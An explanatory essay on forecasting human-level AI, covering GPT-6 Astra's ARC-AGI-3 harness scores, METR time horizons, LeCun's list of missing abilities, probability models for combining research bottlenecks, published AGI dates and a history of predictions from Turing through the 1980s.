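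A model can do well on software tasks partly because it has read a great deal of software. The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to remove that advantage. It consists of turn-based puzzle games on a grid, and the player isn't told the rules or the goal. The player has to work out by experiment how the game responds, decide what would count as winning, and plan how to get there. ARC-AGI-3 therefore comes closer than METR's tasks to testing everything on LeCun's list.

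ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes testing the games on about 500 members of the public. People can solve all of the games. An AI system scores well on a level if it needs no more actions than the median for people who completed that level. A score of 100% is therefore better than an ordinary player would get. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

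OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and ARC Prize published two scores for it the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI built for managing context.

The harnesses differ in what they let the model remember. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained in July that this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Someone organising a house move this way would have to work out the plan again before each phone call, using notes from the earlier calls. The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning from one action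 to the next. When the conversation gets too long, it compresses the earlier part, which OpenAI calls compaction.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings for how much it reasons before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
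| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the bottom row. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 34 points more in OpenAI's harness than with maximum reasoning in the standard one. Many news reports, including The Next Web's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness.

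But the adapter contains no information about the games. The reasoning it preserves comes from the model, and a weaker model benefits much less from the adapter. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol retained reasoning and compaction in July, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra's results come from a different, semi-private set of games, so the two models' scores aren't exactly comparable, but a gap of about 60 points is too large to attribute to the harness.

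The 99.9% is best treated as a capability of the whole system. Astra supplies the reasoning and planning, and OpenAI's software supplies the memory. A customer who uses both gets the higher score. ARC Prize still reports the lower one because it allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games while deciding for itself what to write down. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter.

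The comparison partly supports LeCun's claim and partly counts against it. He was right that memory matters, since limiting it lowered Astra's score by at least a third at every setting. But OpenAI took very little time to connect memory to the other parts, using two settings that its products already had. This was an easy case because the memory only had to last until the end of a game. Forms of memory that persist for months are still much less reliable.

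Astra's play is further evidence against LeCun's claim that language models can't predict the results of actions. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote compact models of unfamiliar games' rules in its own shorthand and used them to plan sequences of moves. In a separate experiment where it could run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then programs for the game's fights and moving guards, and another program that checked Astra's predictions against what happened. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

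Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, says on OpenAI's launch page that this is effectively human parity on the benchmark. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may look back on Astra as the model that brought AGI. ARC Prize does not claim that. Unlike a removal firm, each of its games has a fixed goal and always responds the same way to the same action.

### Messier work and human help

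METR's main tasks are also tidy, with clear instructions and everything needed to do them. METR compares a model with a two-hour horizon to a new employee or freelancer in their first two hours, not to a colleague who has known the project for years. This comparison leaves out most of what persistent memory is for. In January 2026, none of METR's tasks involved going back and forth with another person either. A house move might take 40 hours of work spread over six weeks, and much of the difficulty is waiting for replies and changing the plan when they arrive. A 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks would be poor evidence that a system could manage the move.

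Systems do worse on messier work. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. Figures from inside AI companies show a larger gap between tests and real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 about their own staff's use of AI. He calculates that the systems were 80% reliable on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates derived from METR's tests were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

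Experts who know a field may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR times, so the same task counts as much shorter inside a company. That would explain part of this gap but still leave a factor of three or four. Some of the remaining gap may arise because Naam's estimates extrapolate from a general index of AI capability. Unclear requests and faulty tools can't easily explain it, because he had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for them.

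OpenAI's September data also showed that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully. As horizons lengthen, the time people spend helping may not fall in proportion. METR expects a system that needs half as many interventions to fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention would take longer.

In research, AI models have been more useful as assistants than when working alone. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Earlier that month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was much more favourable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's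 models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but human researchers remained in control, and much of the gain came from using the models as research assistants. Outsiders can't check how METR weighed the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

### Work in the physical world

LeCun can accept most of the successes without giving up his main argument. He already accepts that language models are strong in code, which covers METR's software tasks. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test physical skill, since the model receives each picture as text. In February 2026, Hindustan Times quoted LeCun as saying, "We still don't have a robot that can do what a cat can do." He meant basic physical understanding and control, not high-level reasoning.

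METR's measurements outside software are consistent with this. Horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models' vision is poor. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes, while its horizon on software tasks was about two hours.

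Short horizons can still grow quickly. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended the method to fields including computer use and self-driving and found similar exponential trends from different starting points, though much of the data is less robust than for software. If physical skills follow the same pattern, machines will eventually match LeCun's cat. The method may not suit such skills, though, because it treats tasks that take people longer as harder. A cat's jump onto a shelf takes about a second, and how hard it is for a robot doesn't depend on that duration.

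## Turning a list of missing parts into a date

LeCun gave Fridman a list of missing abilities and a total of at least ten years, but no calculation connecting them. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay on an online forum, makes the reasoning more explicit. It lists six unsolved problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. It concludes that the time until AGI is the time it takes to solve each one. The same list can produce very different dates, depending on how the parts combine.

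### How the parts combine

A removal van can't leave until somebody has packed the slowest room. If an AI system needs every part on a list, its arrival date likewise depends on the part that takes longest, plus the time needed to make the parts work together:

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ) + I

Here T₁ to Tₙ are the times for the parts and I is the time to integrate them. If four parts take two, three, four and seven years and integration takes two more, the system arrives in nine years. Finishing the two-year part tomorrow wouldn't change that. The rapid progress in reasoning since 2024 may therefore have done little to bring LeCun's date closer, if memory or physical planning was always going to take longer.

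Nobody knows these times, so a forecaster has to work with probabilities. Suppose each of four parts has a 70% chance of being ready within five years. If the parts are independent, the chance that all four are ready is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If they are fully correlated, so that they are all ready or all late, the chance is 70%. Having to integrate the parts would lower both figures.

The truth is probably in between, because work on all the parts depends on the same investors, researchers and chips. If, for example, good and bad conditions are equally likely, and each part has a 90% chance in good conditions and a 50% chance in bad ones, each part still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance of having all four is 36%.

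Two more unforeseen parts with the same odds would lower the probability, assuming independence, to 0.7⁶, or 12%. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) gives a reason to expect unforeseen parts. He points out in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that researchers have already overcome several obstacles that once seemed to be the last ones, including general understanding and reasoning, and still don't have AGI.

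A list of missing parts can take a decade to finish even if no single part takes that long. If an unfinished part has the same chance of being finished every year, a 70% chance within five years is about 21% a year. Each part then has an even chance of being ready within about three years. If the parts are independent, it takes 7.6 years to reach an even chance of having all four, and 9.2 years for six. Two years of integration would bring the total for six parts to about 11 years.

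These results also depend on how finely the forecaster divides the list. The forum essay counts data efficiency and generalisation separately, although one better way of learning might provide both. Splitting one of the four parts in two and giving each half a 70% chance lowers the total from 24% to 17%, even though nothing about the research has changed. To keep the total at 24%, each half should have a chance of about 84%, if the two are independent.

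### Reasons the wait could be shorter

The calculation assumes that every part is necessary, that each needs its own advance, and that research continues at today's speed. All three assumptions are open to challenge.

A workaround can replace a missing part. Saved notes, for example, already do some of what a memory that changes the model's weights would do. One advance can also supply several parts, as when training in step-by-step reasoning improved both mathematics and written planning. Finally, AI can speed up research. If the work went twice as fast, five years would bring ten years' progress, and each part's chance of arriving in that time would rise from 70% to 91%.

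| Assumption | Chance that every part is ready in five years |
|---|---|
| Four independent parts | 24% |
| Four independent parts and two unforeseen ones | 12% |
| Four fully correlated parts | 70% |
| Three independent parts, after a workaround or a shared advance | 34% |
| Four independent parts, with research twice as fast | 69% |

Doubling the speed of research brings the estimated date forward much more here than removing a part from the list does. But this assumes that faster research makes every part arrive sooner, which is more plausible for some kinds of research than for others.

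### Effort and insight

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) distinguish between "grind", which takes hard work and money, and "insight", which takes a new and unexpected idea. They think people are fairly good at predicting grind. Even video games, which involve creative work, usually come out reasonably close to the announced date, because developers have made games before and know how long each stage took. In a very large effort, such as the worldwide improvement of computer chips, individual delays and successes also average out.

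Nobody can measure how close a search for an unknown insight is to succeeding. Movers who have packed six of ten rooms can estimate when they will finish, but a mathematician who has spent six years looking for an idea can't say that 60% of the work is done. A forecaster can at best guess the chance of finding the idea in a given year. If that chance were 10% each year, the idea would have about an even chance of being found within seven years and a 12% chance of still being missing after 20.

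Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example. They thought its age hinted that a proof wasn't close, but that any estimate of when it would come would need a very wide margin of error. The hypothesis is an easier case than AI in one respect, because mathematicians know exactly what they have to prove, while AI researchers may not know which idea they lack.

The odds improve if several different ideas would each be enough. If there are three such ideas, each with an independent 30% chance of arriving within five years, the chance that at least one arrives is 66%. Armstrong and Sotala say a forecaster would need good grounds for assuming such alternatives exist. They also say that someone who predicts AGI from the growth of computing power alone first has to show that no new insight is needed.

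LeCun's list contains both kinds of work. Companies can budget for more varied recordings of robots, even if they are expensive. It is much harder to schedule the discovery of a method that lets a model change its weights every day for years without losing what it knew, or one that finds good subgoals for itself. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, LeCun said about problems nobody had encountered yet that "we don't know if there is an easy solution within this framework". That uncertainty is a reason to estimate a minimum time but no maximum, as he did.

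Researchers disagree about which kind of work continual learning needs. In a June post, Patel (2025) compared instructing language models to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. He saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into current models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people probably learn on the job by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning could imitate. He thinks AI systems are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but are improving at both. If he is right, steady effort might be enough.

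### How long earlier parts took

The history of the existing parts might seem a better guide than guesses about the missing ones. The table below gives two measures of how long each existing part took, using dates from the work described in earlier sections.

| Ability | From first idea to working system | Time | Another reasonable choice | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Hopfield's network (1982) to the transformer (2017) | 35 years | Hopfield's network to ChatGPT's saved memories (2024) | 42 years |
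| Stepwise reasoning | Worked examples in prompts (2022) to o1 (2024) | Under 3 years | GPT-4 (2023) to o1 | 18 months |
| Learned planning | LeCun's design (2022) to V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm (2025) | 3 years | First attempts at video prediction by LeCun's group (about 2014) to V-JEPA 2 | 11 years |

Patel treats the gap between GPT-4 and o1, which he puts at two years, as a warning about how long new abilities take to add. Training a model on problems with checkable answers seems simple in hindsight, but researchers had to do a great deal of engineering and abandoned many alternatives along the way. He expects less familiar tasks, such as operating a computer through its screen, to take longer.

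We can't estimate how much longer from the table, because it has only three cases and the time for planning nearly quadruples with a different starting point. "Working" also doesn't mean the same thing in every case, since millions of people use reasoning models, while V-JEPA 2 moved cups in a laboratory. The long wait for recall is a poor guide to how long a part would take today, because researchers in 1982 had neither the computers nor the text to train a large language model.

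The bigger problem is that the table can include only abilities somebody has built, which leaves out the slowest cases. Researchers described catastrophic forgetting in 1989 and still have no general solution, so continual learning would add an entry of "at least 37 years". Averaging only the completed waits would therefore underestimate how long an ability takes to build.

### The memory scores in "A Definition of AGI"

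In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure directly how far AI systems are from AGI. They count a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their list of ten abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from about a century of intelligence-test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and physical skills don't count. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57.

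| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about new problems, including planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Five other abilities combined | 21 | 38 |

Three parts of the test cover memory. Working memory holds the information a system is using at the moment, and GPT-5 got full marks for text but few for sound and images. Storage means learning something new and keeping it, and both models scored zero. In retrieval, both produced ideas and words fluently but got no points for avoiding invented facts. Planning is worth only one point, which GPT-5 earned. The example question asks for a plan for a 14-day trip to three cities, which is much easier than the physical planning LeCun has in mind.

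The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two models, and at that rate it would reach 100 in early 2029. Storage didn't rise at all, so the same method gives no date for it. Henning argues in *Continual Learning* that forecasting becomes impossible when an ability shows no measurable progress, and that any confident AGI date is then an illusion.

There can be progress even while the score stays at zero. The sparse method described earlier greatly reduced forgetting in one experiment, though one experiment isn't enough to establish a trend.

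Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest components limit its power. They acknowledge that their total score can hide such a weakness, since a system could score 90 and still have a form of amnesia. Reynolds (2025) similarly objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that points for speed can make up for having no memory.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescored the results with geometric means, which multiply the scores before taking a root, so one very low score pulls down the result. GPT-5 earned about 67% of the points for fluent retrieval and none for avoiding invented facts. The ordinary average is 33.5%, but the geometric mean is 0.1%. This method is closer to the rule that the slowest part decides the date, although a mean near zero doesn't measure how soon that part will improve.

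The storage score also depends on whether workarounds count. By 2025, an assistant with saved notes could often pass one of the test's examples, recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day. Hendrycks and colleagues call such substitutes "capability contortions" and argue that long contexts take a lot of computation and won't scale to work that builds up over weeks, and that searching a database isn't the same as learning from experience.

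The memory tests described earlier support them only in part, since saved notes worked well for personal facts but poorly for recurring mistakes. Notes may therefore be enough for an assistant to remember an address but not to get better at its job.

### Published dates

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, by Adam Khoja and Laura Hiscott (2025), turns these scores into a forecast. Khoja is one of the researchers behind the definition. He and Hiscott sort advances into ordinary engineering, standard breakthroughs such as the first reasoning models, and paradigm shifts on the scale of the transformer. They think continual learning needs a breakthrough, probably a standard one, and ordinary engineering can provide the other missing parts.

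Some of their evidence is strong. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's models went from 43.8% to 70.8% in 15 months, and people average 88.9%. Their case is weaker on understanding the physical world, the ability LeCun stresses most. On IntPhys 2, which asks whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models scored only slightly above chance. Khoja and Hiscott say that significant improvement from ordinary engineering wouldn't surprise them, but they had no upward trend to cite.

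Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note to readers of his essay with Hiscott, he said newer models had made him more confident in those figures. A system can't score above 95 without earning more than half the points for storage, so his forecast implies at least a 50% chance of substantial progress on storage by the end of 2028, because the chance of having all the parts can't exceed the chance of having any particular one. Hendrycks and colleagues gave no date in October 2025, saying only that a score of 100 was unlikely within a year.

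Hassabis reached a similar date from a shorter list. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, he still thought in early 2026 that AGI "could arrive in 5 years", but later that year he settled on 2028 or 2029. A commenter in the forum discussion *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* had already objected that Hassabis didn't seem sure his list was complete, and saw no justification for expecting such old problems to be solved so quickly. The objection applies even more strongly to the 2028 or 2029 estimate, which leaves less time to solve them.

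Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, is often cited on the other side. In October 2025 he said useful AI agents were about a decade away. Khoja and Hiscott present this as a forecast of AGI, but 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes it as a forecast about agents. In December 2025, after trying new programming tools, Karpathy wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". He didn't give a new date, so it is unclear whether he still expects useful agents to take a decade.

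Patel forecasts continual learning and AGI separately. In December 2025 he thought a company would probably release something called continual learning in 2026, but that reaching human level at it might take another 5 to 10 years. He expected AGI, which he defined as the ability to fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, in "the next decade or two". He predicted that by 2030 there would be good progress on continual learning and a new list of missing parts.

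People at Anthropic have been much more optimistic about continual learning. Amodei said in August 2025 that it might not be as difficult as it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas expected a satisfying solution in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. In a June 2025 reply to Patel, one of the scenario's writers gave a 50% chance of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028. OpenAI has set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. The company may not think that date is the most likely one, and an automated researcher could fall well short of AGI.

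| Who, and when | What should arrive | Main reason for the date | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2024 and April 2026 | Human-level AI, including physical skills | Many missing parts and unknown problems | 2034 at the earliest; in 2026, not before 2031 |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | AI agents that work well | Agents at the time were poor | About 2035 |
| Patel, December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | Gradual progress after a first partial version | 2030 to 2035 |
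| Hassabis, 2026 | AI that can do nearly any cognitive task | A few gaps that need two or three years | 2028 or 2029 |
| Khoja, October 2025, later reaffirmed | A score above 95 in "A Definition of AGI" | One standard breakthrough and ordinary engineering | 50% by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2030 |
| *AI 2027* writer, June 2025 | Human-like learning on the job | AI speeds up the research | 50% by the end of 2028 |
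| OpenAI, 2026 | An automated AI researcher | Company target | March 2028 |

Different definitions account for part of the spread. LeCun's robots would probably arrive after Khoja's model even if the two men agreed about everything else. But in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that people using the same definition and data still reach very different dates.

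### Whether AI will speed up the research

Comparing Patel's forecast with that of the *AI 2027* writer nearly isolates the reason. They largely agreed about when AI could do a small firm's taxes from start to finish, and the writer said they seriously disagreed only about continual learning. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds of human-like learning by 2032, while the writer gave even odds by 2028.

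The writer expected AI to outdo the best human programmers by about early 2028. Research would then accelerate, and ideas that might otherwise have come in 2032 would arrive before the end of 2028. If research ran at its normal speed until early 2028, it would then have to fit more than four years of progress into about ten months, which is roughly five times its normal speed.

Patel finds it very implausible that an automated researcher could discover how to learn like a person while lacking the learning abilities of a child. He also points out that AI companies pay for training environments that teach models to use particular programs, such as Excel. They wouldn't need to do that, he argues, if they expected models to learn on the job soon. The second argument is weaker, because a company may want to sell a model that can use Excel now, even if it expects a better one in two years.

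Later events have weakened his first argument too. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the research-level problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier even though it doesn't learn the way a child does, so some very difficult intellectual work doesn't require that ability. But a program can check those answers, whereas confirming that a system keeps learning for a year requires a long trial or a convincing substitute for one.

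Research has also begun to speed up earlier than the writer's account required, though by less. METR estimated a 1.9-fold speedup at Anthropic. If that rate continued and applied fully to continual learning, the seven years to Patel's date of 2032 would shrink to about four, moving the date to 2029. Both conditions are doubtful. METR's estimate covers overall improvement, much of which may come from doing known kinds of work faster, and Patel may already have allowed for some help from AI.

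Not all the short forecasts depend on automated research. Khoja expects the breakthrough partly because large companies are now working on it, and Hassabis thinks the gaps he identifies need only a few years' work. The short estimates of general ability all assume that any missing idea will arrive within about three years. The *AI 2027* writer gives the most specific reason for believing this, but it also requires the most to be true. Greenblatt expected fully automated AI research before AI could learn as efficiently as the best people, yet his own middle estimate for dramatic change was around 2032.

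Faster research would help least with LeCun's version of the goal. An AI system can write a new training program in minutes, but if the program needs recordings of robots in thousands of kitchens, somebody still has to put robots in those kitchens and wait while they attempt the tasks.

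## Predictions of human-level AI since 1950

Khoja's and Hassabis's dates are still in the future, but researchers have been predicting human-level AI for more than 75 years, and most of the early deadlines passed long ago. Some of the famous failures are less clear-cut than their reputation suggests. One forecast came with an economic argument that people rarely quote, and the person credited with another denied making it.

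### Turing and the imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing made the earliest well-known forecast of human-level AI. Turing (1950) proposed an "imitation game" in which an interrogator questions a person and a computer in writing and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about 50 years, a computer with about 10⁹ bits of storage could play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. The computer would therefore have to fool interrogators at least 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they guessed at random.

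Turing counted storage in binary digits, which makes 10⁹ about 125 megabytes. Home computers had more than that by 2000, but no program played the game that well. Years later, a program called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, won a contest of this kind. Many news reports said it had passed Turing's test, but the philosopher Diane Proudfoot says it had not in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

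Proudfoot also calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around the start of this century. In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. His 1950 forecast still failed, but it was for a much easier version of the game. The 1952 forecast is a minimum, like LeCun's forecast of at least a decade, so it will prove too pessimistic if a machine passes the harder version before 2052.

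Turing's third forecast in the 1950 paper was that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". In 2024, Yann LeCun still disputed that machines think.

### Simon's ten years and twenty years

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that machines that think, learn and create already existed. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, with whom he later shared the Turing Award. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), contains four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements.

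The chess prediction came true in 1997, after 40 years instead of ten, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The theorem prediction is harder to date, because the date depends on how much human help is allowed. In 1976, nine years after the deadline, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. But people had proposed the theorem more than a century earlier, and Appel and Haken worked out the strategy of the proof themselves and used the computer to check a very large number of cases. The predictions about music and psychology are too vague to date exactly.

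None of the four was a prediction of human-level AI. Simon did say that machines would come to handle the same range of problems as the human mind, but he set no deadline beyond "in a visible future". According to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2020), he also warned his audience that there were still very few successful programs of the kind he was describing, including one that could tell the letter O from the letter A.

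Simon's other famous forecast does sound like a prediction of human-level AI. He wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online tracker of predictions, dates this to 1965, which makes the deadline 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and tracked down many of the originals, dates it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980.

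Muehlhauser also quotes the passage that follows, in which Simon argued that "comparative advantage" would decide which jobs machines took. Firms would automate the tasks in which machines had the greatest lead over people and leave people the tasks in which the lead was smallest. Simon expected people to keep some manual work, some control of machinery such as earth-movers, some kinds of problem-solving, and services that depend on meeting face to face. Because of this passage, Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting anything like human-level AI.

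The passage supports that doubt less than it may seem to, because people can have a comparative advantage in something even when machines are better at everything. Suppose a machine packs boxes twice as fast as a person and does accounts a thousand times as fast. A removal firm with only one such machine would use it for the accounts and pay people to pack. Simon's economic forecast is therefore consistent with a literal reading of his technical one, which was wrong because no machine in 1980 could do the firm's packing.

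The passage shows that Simon expected people to keep working. His machines would have fallen short of what surveys now call high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. He also left people much of the work of dealing with rough, irregular surroundings, which LeCun still considers the hard part.

### Good's moving date

I. J. Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker, is unusual among the early forecasters because he gave several dates over more than a decade. Muehlhauser collected them:

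| Forecast made in | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | About 1979, with a range of roughly 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | Machines taking over the hardest problems of science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" | More likely than not before the end of the century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

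The range in the first row comes from Good's formula, 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". The formula applied only if somebody built the machine within the next 100 years, which he considered likely but not certain.

In 1962 he explained some of his reasoning. He thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, but one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine and ask it to design a better one. He put the cost at about $500 million, but said this could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

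Between 1959 and 1970, Good's central date moved about 15 years later. That is more than the 11 years that had passed, so by his own estimates the goal was getting further away. Some of this might be explained by his change of goal from a useful artificial brain to an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. But he probably didn't think the two were many years apart, because in 1959 he already expected the artificial brain to set off an "explosion" of ever better machines. The last of his ranges ended in 2004.

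### Minsky and the Life quotation

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, was cautious at first. In 1961 he said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime"; he was 33 then and died in 2016. In 1967 he was much more definite, writing that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" and that few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines. A generation is usually 25 or 30 years, so the deadline passed in the 1990s and the prediction failed, as Simon's twenty-year prediction had.

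A much more extreme forecast, included in many lists of AI's mistakes, comes from a November 1970 Life magazine article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later its powers would be "incalculable".

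Muehlhauser cites two histories of AI which report that Minsky denied the quotation in writing at the time. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said that Darrach had made it up. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said that Darrach described seeing the robot hurry from office to office, although it had never been running during Darrach's visits.

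Other parts of the article are wrong. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth. According to one of the histories, the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

Minsky's account isn't fully reliable either. He recalled that around 1970 he agreed with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to 400 years. Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy saying anything like this before 1977, or of Minsky agreeing with it before 1981. By then both men had seen the early hopes fail. An eight-year forecast in 1970 would also have been similar to some other predictions of the time. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later wrote that McCarthy had started Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent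 machine within a decade.

Minsky may have said something close to the quotation, but the only evidence is an article full of errors. The 1967 forecast is a much safer example of his optimism because he wrote it himself.

### What other researchers expected

Most early papers on AI gave no date for human-level AI. Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it, which would leave optimists overrepresented among the recorded predictions.

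Some researchers were sceptical. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could read printed letters faster than a person if somebody programmed it properly. John Pierce, who ran research at Bell Labs, replied, "How long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that the next ten or twenty years would bring remarkable advances in one branch of AI, but he thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, wrote in 1960 that people and computers might work as partners for ten years or 500 before machines could manage alone.

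The first survey of researchers, in 1972, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human.

| Expected wait from 1972 | Implied date | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | By 1992 | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 1992 to 2022 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 42% |

The largest group was right, and the other two, nearly six in ten of the respondents, expected human-level AI too soon. Even Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, whose definition of AGI is among the most generous, did not publish their claim that it had arrived until 2023.

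The survey didn't ask people how confident they were, so it counted someone who leaned slightly towards 40 years the same as someone who was certain. It may also have come too late to represent what the field believed when Simon and Minsky made their forecasts, because by 1972 translation programs had disappointed their funders and many researchers were becoming more cautious. But it does show that within two years of the Life article, the article's forecast of three to eight years was far from the usual view.

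### The boom of the 1980s

AI attracted a great deal of money again in the 1980s, then lost much of it. Most of the excitement was about expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists to one narrow job, though people sometimes count the episode as another failed prediction of human-level AI. An expert system at the Digital Equipment Corporation worked out which parts a customer's computer order needed, and by 1986 the company estimated that the system was saving it $40 million a year. Over the decade the industry grew from a few million dollars to billions.

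Muehlhauser concludes that the hype was mainly about what such programs would earn, rather than about matching a human mind, though he calls the evidence mixed. Japan's government did announce a ten-year plan for "intelligent computers" in 1981, and a Fortune article the next year opened by comparing machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution. But most of that article described how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. In 1984 senior researchers held a panel to warn the field about raising expectations too high. The term "AI winter", for a collapse in funding and interest, comes from that discussion.

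Muehlhauser also notes that a large collection of published forecasts includes only three predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the computer scientist David Waltz. In all three, they extrapolated the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. The predictions had little to do with expert systems. This evidence is useful but limited because, as Muehlhauser warns, the collection is far from a fair sample.

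### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

That collection began as a database of 257 statements about the future of AI, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had gathered from the literature since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala found that 95 of the statements gave some kind of date for human-level AI, and used these to test popular beliefs about how people forecast it.

They first had to turn each prediction into a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, Armstrong took the midpoint. If a forecaster named a year with a 50% chance, he took that year, and if a source reported several experts' predictions, he used the middle one. When someone had predicted only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged.

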